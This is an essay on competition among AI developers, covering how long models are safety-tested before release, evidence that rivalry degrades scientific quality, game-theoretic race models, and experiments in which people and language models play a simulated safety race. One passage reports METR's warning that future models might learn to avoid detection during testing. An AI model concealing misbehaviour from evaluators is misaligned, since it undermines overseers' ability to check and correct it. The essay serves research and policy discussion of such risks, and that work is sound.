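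The late and missing reports don't prove that the companies skipped the tests. Google called its first release experimental, and OpenAI's reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1 is defensible if the model was less capable than those it had already assessed. But people who used these models in the first weeks had to trust that the testing was adequate, and outside experts could not point out gaps in it before the launch. There is also no good evidence that a rival caused any of these delays. A company may publish late because it launched early, or because it gives the report a low priority.

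### Testing times up to late 2026

No developer publishes a consistent record of how long it tests each model. The most useful list is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which the blogger miclchen collected dates from system cards and evaluators' reports up to spring 2026. The table adds SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models.

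| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 28 days from first access to launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days from access to launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
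| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days from first access to launch |

These periods are all far shorter than GPT-4's six months, but they haven't declined steadily since early 2025. METR needed 22 days to reach preliminary results on GPT-5 and only 10 on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released three months later that was probably a smaller change. SecureBio's time increased. It assessed two versions of GPT-5.5 in 8 days, and half a year later it had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and submitting its final report. It spent part of those 18 days waiting for updated versions, but the wait gave OpenAI time to make repairs.

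The time between a tester's first findings and the launch may be more informative than the total, because that is when a company can act on a bad result. OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after receiving preliminary results from METR, and released GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after receiving them from SecureBio. The two testers were looking for different dangers, though, so these cases hardly show a trend.

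Developers also now delay models on safety grounds, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, so pressure from rivals evidently didn't always determine release dates in 2026. It is less clear whether testing has kept up with the models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. A week of testing in 2026 could accomplish more than a week in 2024 if agents speed up testing as much as development. Otherwise, each week of testing has to cover more changes to the model.

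A longer test before release would not help answer some questions. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR warned that future models might show fewer signs of bad behaviour because they had learned to avoid detection. It concluded that evaluators could not rule this out with the usual tests before a launch, because doing so takes deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI had given METR some help of this kind by closely monitoring its own use of the model and sharing the incidents it found. With those records, an evaluator may learn more in two weeks than it would in two months with only the finished model.

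### Rushed work in structural biology

Nobody has measured how competition affects the quality of AI safety testing, because there is no common measure of that quality. Structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, do have a common measure for their work. They deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the archive to test whether scientists do worse work when they fear that someone else will publish first.

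The study compared 16,215 protein structures from ordinary university and industry laboratories. It predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts that researchers could have known before they started. A structure at the 90th percentile of predicted citations was 4 percentage points more likely to be part of a race than one at the 10th percentile, an increase of about 60%. Researchers also took about two and a half months less to deposit it after collecting their data, or 11% of the usual time, and its quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical structure at the 90th percentile is worse than about three-quarters of those at the 10th.

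The difficulty of important proteins seems to explain little of the effect on quality, which shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein accounted for the proteins' size and complexity. They also examined 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups that set out to map as many proteins as possible. Fewer than a fifth of those structures appeared in a journal article, against 83% of the others, so these groups had much less reason to care about being first. They spent slightly more time on promising proteins, rather than less, and the quality of their work fell less as a protein's promise rose.

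Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This part of the study bears most directly on AI companies because only the belief about rivals changed. But this was a survey, and people may behave differently when their own careers are at stake.

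The reward for being first to publish a protein structure is modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. If scientists cut corners for a reward like that, executives with billions of dollars of revenue at risk might well do the same. But executives also have more to lose from a bad product than scientists do from a mediocre structure, which rarely leads to a lawsuit or regulatory action.

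The comparison has other limits. The study measured the quality of the finished structures, but a company could test a model's safety poorly and still, by luck, launch a good model. A 0.7 standard deviation drop in the quality of protein structures therefore can't be converted into a number of missed dangers. The scientists also checked their own work, while AI companies have separate safety teams and outside testers, who can object to a launch date even if they can't change it.

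Mistakes are also easier to undo in structural biology than in AI. Other scientists eventually redo many of the poor structures and recover most of the lost quality, although each repeat costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. An AI company can repair a model after launch too, but by then people are using it, and the company can't take back any faulty copies they have downloaded.

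## When knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race safer or more dangerous

The researchers in Hill and Stein's survey did fewer checks when they thought a project was competitive. What a company knows about its rivals' capabilities partly determines how competitive it thinks its race is. In game theorists' models of simplified races, whether such knowledge makes a disaster more or less likely depends mainly on how much developers mind losing, how much speed they gain by skimping on safety, and how reliably a small lead wins.

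### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

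A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains the equivalent of only a tenth of the full range of capability, which seldom changes the winner. When μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping its precautions if the strongest is careful.

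Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choices, in each of three cases. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

### How much safety each team chooses

A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win. But if it would have won anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely. The team chooses the level of safety at which these two effects balance, and the calculation is simplest for two teams.

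With no information, both teams choose the same safety s, and each has a half chance of winning. Winning instead of letting the rival win is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. A small cut of ε in safety raises the chance of winning by ε/μ, so the team gains esε/μ. It loses ε/2, because the extra risk matters only in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

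s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.

With private information, a team of capability x expects to beat any weaker rival, which gives it a chance of x/μ. A strong team will probably win without taking risks, so it has more to lose from recklessness. The balance comes out at

s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

With public information, the leader has to discourage the second team from overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team could win by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which the second team values at (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s. The safest choice that meets this condition is

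s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose e is 1 and two companies have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of a disaster is 40%. If both know each other's capabilities, the stronger one chooses only 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. But if the weaker company's capability were 0.1, knowing this would lead the stronger one to choose complete safety instead of 0.6.

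### The average risk

Averaging the risk of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have by chance shows which kind of information is more dangerous overall. For two teams with private information, the average risk is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) when μ is less than 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3μ²) when it is greater. With public information, the average risk is e/μ − e²/(3μ²) when μ is at least e. The table gives results from these formulas and the corresponding ones for five teams.

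| Teams | μ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues' main conclusion was that danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. They note that their formulas include exceptions. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information until μ reaches about 1.67. With an enmity of 1, the two are equally dangerous up to a μ of 1, and public information is more dangerous above that.

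This happens because teams take large risks in different situations. With private information, only a weak team takes large risks, and it can win only if its rival is weak too. With public information, the leader takes large risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong. As μ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls quickly, but the two teams are still often close. When μ is 10 and e is 1, the risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

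The number of teams can matter more than what they know. At the values in the table, going from two teams to five raises the risk by 17 to 33 percentage points, whether information is private or public. With five teams, switching between private and public information changes the risk by at most 5 points. Someone is usually close to the leader when there are five teams. Extra teams reduce the risk only when information is private and μ is high, because a weak team then rarely beats all the others. For example, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

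Teams without any information are the safest in every row, but AI companies in 2026 are not much like them. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be, so they were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities. Today's developers test their own models constantly, so better forecasting of rivals would move them from something like private information towards public information.

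It is also doubtful that a developer becomes less careful when it learns about its own capabilities. In the comments on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the model, one reader objected that a company might invest much more in safety once its leaders believed their own work was becoming dangerous. The reader noted that the objection doesn't apply to information about rivals. OpenAI's pause of GPT-6 Astra was similar to the response the reader described.

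In the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) were more cautious about applying their results, writing that the model could help make AI development safer if its results held in more realistic models.

### When a small lead does not guarantee a win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this assumption with a variable called decisiveness (m), which sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A player whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). If m is 0, each player is equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version.

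The published article is about two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applied the same model to firms or states developing advanced AI.

The effect of decisiveness is easiest to see when two players are equally capable and know it. Solving the model for this case gives each player a safety of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

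| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.5 | Safety chosen by equal rivals | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 73% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 99% | 0.22 | 78% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 0.11 | 89% |

When m is 2, skipping precautions improves a player's chances of winning so little that even equally capable rivals take every precaution, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model they would take none.

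Revealing capabilities therefore reduces competition between players who learn that they are far apart, but it may lead players who learn that they are close to cut their precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the average risk with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44. They found that private information was more dangerous than public information when decisiveness was below 6, and less dangerous when it was above 6.

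Lower decisiveness makes a weaker player more likely to win, which is dangerous because weaker players tend to take more risks, but it also gives every player less reason to cut corners. Close rivals who can see each other's capabilities respond strongly to this weaker incentive and quickly become more careful. Players who can't see their rivals' capabilities respond more slowly, because a weak player never learns that it is effectively out of the race and should stop taking risks.

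A decisiveness of 6 is high but not extreme. With μ at 1.44, the average capability gap between two players is 0.48. At a decisiveness of 6, a player with that advantage would win about 95% of the time if both took the same precautions. Public information isn't necessarily much more dangerous when decisiveness is above 6. In a completely decisive race with the same e and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5% with either kind of information. Public information becomes clearly worse in such a race only when μ is higher.

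Emery-Xu and colleagues also allowed the loser's precautions to affect the risk, because a developer that comes second may still build or test something dangerous. This makes both players less careful, because each developer's precautions slow only itself while its rival shares the benefit. With an enmity of 0.9 and the risk split equally between winner and loser, equal rivals who know they are equal choose 45% less safety than they would if only the winner's precautions counted. AI companies resemble this case, since several offer powerful models at the same time. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that policymakers should in this case concentrate on keeping the most capable developers careful, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

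When capabilities are private, players in these models still know how likely each possible value of a rival's capability is, so their estimates are right on average. Real companies may consistently overestimate or underestimate each other, and the models leave out the effect of correcting such errors. The players also choose their level of safety only once, whereas firms in the races that Fudenberg and Koh study watch each other and respond over time.

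### Evidence from earlier technology races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

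Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible count of Soviet missiles might have prevented a dangerous race. That may be right about the years before 1961. But the United States kept building after it learned the true count that year, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so a mistaken estimate can't explain most of the build-up.

The space race shows how public information can make close rivals hurry. President Eisenhower gave little priority to speed in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then failed to launch a satellite in December and reached orbit in January. South Africa, by contrast, developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and had six by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and each has other plausible explanations.

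The first atomic bomb is a more useful example because decisiveness changed during the project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast accurately how long the work would take. Secrecy and spending grew, and the project took up 0.4% of US economic output by 1944. The war was also getting worse, so greater certainty about the technology was only one reason to hurry. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

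### How decisive AI competition is

No one has measured the decisiveness of AI competition. Emery and colleagues suggest in a 2022 draft that it depends on where progress comes from. If developers advance mostly by adding computing power to known methods, the current leader will probably stay ahead. If they have to find the right algorithm among many possibilities, a weaker company could get lucky. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of countries racing towards superintelligence, uses almost the same formula as the draft for the chance of winning. The formula divides the leader's advantage by the amount of technological uncertainty, so a small lead matters less when nobody is sure how to succeed.

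Both kinds of progress matter now. Forecasts of several 2025 benchmark scores were accurate, which suggests that much of the progress was steady. But DeepSeek's low-cost models and Google's delays with Gemini 3.5 Pro show that resources alone don't determine who is ahead.

The effect of openness also depends on enmity, which includes how much a company loses when its rival wins. A single launch may be fairly decisive, since spending can shift to a new model within weeks. But a company that comes second keeps most of its business and can try again a few months later, so enmity should be low. Low enmity favours openness even when a small lead is certain to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model with enmity (e) at 0.2 and μ at 1, the risk is 44% with private information and 19% with public information.

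In a race to build AI that can do AI research, the leader could use its model to build the next one faster, and a small lead could grow into a large one. OpenAI's Codex team had a mild version of this advantage when it used GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. If companies came to believe that the first to automate research would stay ahead for good, decisiveness and enmity would both be high, and news that a rival was close could be very dangerous.

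Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and secrecy in the final stages or in well-established fields. In 2023 they cited experts who expected human-level AI to be decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast implied, so their case for openness may no longer apply to the most advanced research. They also warned that unfounded hype could increase the risk by making rivals think the race was more decisive than it was, and that a player may cut corners if it believes its rival considers the race decisive, even if it doesn't think so itself.

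Together, the models suggest that companies competing over ordinary product launches would probably be safer if they knew each other's capabilities. They suggest the opposite for closely matched companies that each expect the winner to take nearly everything. Both conclusions depend on simplified assumptions, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn in their summary against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

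### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a race for money. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who went further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

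Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

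When the maximum risk was 90%, two players could expect about 7 units each if they always chose Unsafe and 59 each if they always chose Safe. But safety was hard to sustain, because in a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player could choose Unsafe just once, win by half a step and expect about 99 units.

The race was therefore completely decisive, and each player could see both sides' past choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, but not the rival's current choice. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, equal rivals face the greatest danger under these conditions. But Fernández Domingos and Han gave every pair the same information, so we can't tell from their results whether hiding it would have made players more careful. A version that hid the rival's progress from half the pairs could test this.

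Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The group with a 10% maximum risk chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the 10% group's higher rate was no longer statistically significant.

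Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations and found that the strongest predictor of a player's choice was what the rival had just done. In one of their simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. This result concerns a rival's conduct rather than its capability. It could make a race safer or more dangerous, because players may follow a rival's example whether the rival is careful or cuts corners. But earlier rounds influence both players, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of one choice on the next.

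The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant in an analysis that included the player's first choice, and not significant without it. After choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were more likely than those behind to choose it again, possibly because people who often choose Unsafe also tend to get ahead. Fear of falling behind may still matter a great deal in real companies, but this experiment is only modest evidence that it does.

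The participants also behaved very differently from the simplified players in game theory. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when successful strategies spread strongly, an evolutionary model of the same game predicts Unsafe choices 99.2% of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98.0% at the middle one and 1.9% at the highest. The participants chose Unsafe between 56% and 64% of the time at all three levels. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the general pattern only by assuming much more random behaviour. If people respond so weakly to a large change in risk, executives may also respond less sharply to information about rivals than the race models predict.

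### Language models playing the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the two-player race under the same rules and collected 60 records of play from each model. They compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people and tested which facts best predicted each player's later choices.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices | Best predictor of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 17% | Gap in progress |
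| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 54% | No clear one |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Some models responded to risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 54% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5.4 nano had almost the same average as people, but its choices depended little on its rival's last choice.

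The researchers also ran races with three to five copies of the same model. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, as one would expect if it feared falling behind. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about equally often in both positions, 84% when leading and 87% when last. When the instructions described GPT-5 nano's company as run by a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suggest that the more reckless players had taken the lead by choosing Unsafe. As in the experiment with people, all the players saw the same information, so these races don't test the effect of secrecy either.

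It isn't clear that every model understood the game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected earnings. Larger models may do much better, but a model can make a sensible-looking choice without having worked out its consequences.

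The instructions had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied. For the models they tested this way, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that asked one of these models how to respond to a rival could get opposite advice depending on how it described its attitude to risk.

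## Watching whether rivals slow down

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a rival's most recent move predicted people's choices better than the risk of losing everything did. AI executives have also suggested that their choices depend on what rivals do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 about whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join, and he replied "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and examine when two competing firms would stop without such an agreement.

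### The level at which a firm stops

In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own level of technology and fall with its rival's. The leader's level determines the hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Only developing the technology is dangerous, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

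Take a firm whose rival has already stopped. If it stops too, it earns its current profit forever. If it continues for a short time dt, its future profits grow by a fraction a·dt, where a is the proportional gain from advancing. But with probability λ·dt, where λ is the hazard rate, a disaster destroys them all. The firm earns its profit during that short time either way, so its discount rate doesn't affect the choice. It should continue while a is greater than λ and stop when

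a = λ.

Suppose that a stays at 0.2 per year and that the hazard rate after t years of development is 0.02t. The two are equal after ten years, so the firm stops then. After five years, another year of development would add about 20% to its profits and carry about a 10% risk of losing them, so continuing is worthwhile.

Now suppose that both firms are still developing at t = 10 and that each would see immediately if the other stopped. One firm can safely stop first, because the other's best choice is then to stop too. The first firm doesn't need a promise from its rival, as long as it knows that the rival will see it stop and act in its own interest. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with perfect observation, no equilibrium takes the technology past this threshold.

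A firm that stopped at t = 5, however, would see its rival continue to t = 10, so neither firm stops early. If each year of a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by 10%, two firms advancing together gain only 10% a year, and both would be better off if they stopped together at t = 5. Perfect observation prevents an endless race in this example, but the race is still very dangerous, because the chance of a disaster rises from 22% by t = 5 to 63% by t = 10.

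The firms can also stop at different times. Suppose half of the 0.2 gain comes from taking customers from an equally advanced rival. Fudenberg and Koh's formula for this kind of competition implies that a firm whose rival never started would stop at about t = 7, because it has few customers left to win. The race between two active firms then ends between t = 7 and t = 10.

### When a stop takes time to notice

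An AI company that stopped training stronger models would look much the same from outside for a while, because it could still launch models it had already trained. The detection lag is the time between a company's change of conduct and its competitors noticing it. During the lag, a firm that stops first loses profits as its rival progresses, and the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% per unit of time and its rival's progress lowers them by 25%. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard rate is 1, so if the unit is a year, a race would last only a year on average before a disaster. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a firm, in multiples of its current annual profit.

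| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The firm stops first and its rival notices after a month on average | 9.1 |
| The firm stops first and its rival notices after a year on average | 4.7 |
| Both firms race until a disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops first and its rival never notices | 0.7 |

A firm does better by stopping first than by racing as long as the average lag is shorter than 15 years. With a longer lag, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes a disaster certain. Each firm expects its rival to keep racing until the rival sees it stop, so neither gains by stopping. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.

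Fifteen years is far longer than any AI company could hide a stop, but the figure depends heavily on the model's random lags, which always leave some chance that the rival notices almost immediately. If the lag were fixed, the limit would be about 2.3 years. If the firms also discounted the future at a rate of 1 a year instead of 0.1, it would be about eight months. Lags that are quite plausible in AI could therefore keep impatient companies from stopping.

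When detection is faster than the limit, every race in this example ends. But each firm would rather stop second and keep its lead, so both may continue past the threshold. With an average detection lag of one month, a firm gains about half a year's profit by stopping second instead of first. Each month that both continue costs each firm slightly more than that, so holding out for long isn't worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the average lag.

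### Doubts about whether a rival would stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival would respond sensibly to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever happened. They call the belief that the rival is not of this kind "trust".

Two firms can then stop one after the other, with the first counting on the second to follow, or together, on a date they both expect. Faster detection makes it easier to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it makes it harder to stop together, because each firm is more tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Waiting a month for confirmation adds little danger compared with waiting years.

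With the same numbers as before, the two ways of stopping need these levels of trust, stated as the probability that the rival is willing to stop:

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

With a lag of four years, the firms race until a disaster if trust is below 7%. Between 7% and 30%, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect. Above 30%, a firm does better by stopping first, so the race can't be certain to go on forever. The chance that two willing firms never stop then falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing. With a one-month lag and 50% trust, that chance is at most 0.3%.

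Two firms with 8% trust can stop together when the lag is four years. If better monitoring cuts the lag to two years or one, they can't cooperate in either way, and a disaster is certain. At six months they can cooperate again, because stopping first has become worthwhile. Moderately fast monitoring can therefore be worse than slow monitoring.

This reversal affects only a narrow range of beliefs in the example. Firms with more than about 12% trust can cooperate in at least one way at every lag, and firms with less than 7% cannot stop together at any lag. The required levels of trust are also low because the danger is so extreme. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, stopping first would need 13% trust instead of 5%, even with instant detection. Hassabis and Amodei's remarks suggest that both would like to stop together, but neither said he would stop first.

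### Firms that can pause and resume

The threshold in *Racing to Ruin* depends on the assumption that a firm that stops can't resume. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so could support a stop well before the threshold, but could also sustain a race beyond it. Their September 2026 companion paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, lets each firm choose any speed from zero to one at every moment. A safety level, representing the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the leading firm's technology is at or below the safety level. If the technology is above that level, the danger continues, even during a pause, until the safety level catches up.

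Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. As an illustration, let a firm's own progress raise its profits by 40% per level of technology, let its rival's lower them by 20%, and let g be 0.5 levels a year. Suppose also that the hazard rate is constant whenever the leader is above the safety level. If firms respond only to current levels of technology and safety, the outcomes are:

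| Hazard rate above the safety level | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.2 | Pacing only |

Racing adds 0.5 levels a year to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2), or 0.1 a year, so both would rather race than pace when the hazard rate is below 0.1. A firm gains 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 a year, from its own extra speed, so when the hazard rate is above 0.2, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.1 and 0.2, both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone, because a rival that expects a race will keep racing.

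Faster safety research helps because firms then gain less speed by racing. If g were 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.08. But pacing fails if safety is too far behind. With a hazard rate of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about a year. Otherwise they race, although they would have paced had they started at the safety level.

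Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, after a fixed lag of L years. Both firms pace, and each threatens to race forever if it sees that the other has sped up. A firm that secretly races gets L years of extra progress before its rival can respond, and it keeps the resulting lead. In the example with a hazard rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit and secret racing is worth

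6.67 − 2.67e^(−0.15L).

That is 4 with no lag, so the threat works. It reaches 5 when L is about 3.1, and pacing breaks down at any longer lag. The tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard rate. It is only about six months at a rate of 0.11, but at 0.2 or above firms can sustain pacing at any lag. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

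Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside each company and track its unreleased models. This would reveal both capability and conduct, since repeated capability measurements show how fast a company is moving. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, visible progress makes rivals hurry because either firm can end the race by moving first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither firm can do that, and visible progress lets each respond before the other has built a large lead. Which model fits better depends on whether companies expect one launch to end the race.

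### Sharing news of progress and sharing findings

A company can learn from an evaluator's report that its rival is ahead without learning how to catch up. It learns both when the rival publishes its research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A developer that reaches very advanced AI early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

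A month's delay gives safety researchers more time, but in Gan's main example, a racing developer accepts it only if it lowers the total hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) by about 0.083. Under a common rule that served all three developers' joint interests, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the difference. The other 0.005 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

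If every developer published its findings at once, all three would work from the same frontier and none could gain a head start. Each would weigh all of the added risk against the time saved, and so choose the same pace as under the common rule. In the example, this stretches the final stage of development from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario. If Gan assumes 25% instead, the common rule cuts the chance to 3.8%.

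News of progress has no such effect in this model, because the leader keeps its head start. But real publication would fall well short of Gan's ideal. A delayed release still gives the publisher a lead, developers can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they read. Published findings could also make misuse easier, and the hazard in Gan's model covers loss of control over AI but not misuse. Developers would also be reluctant to publish, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest.

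### Laggards who give up

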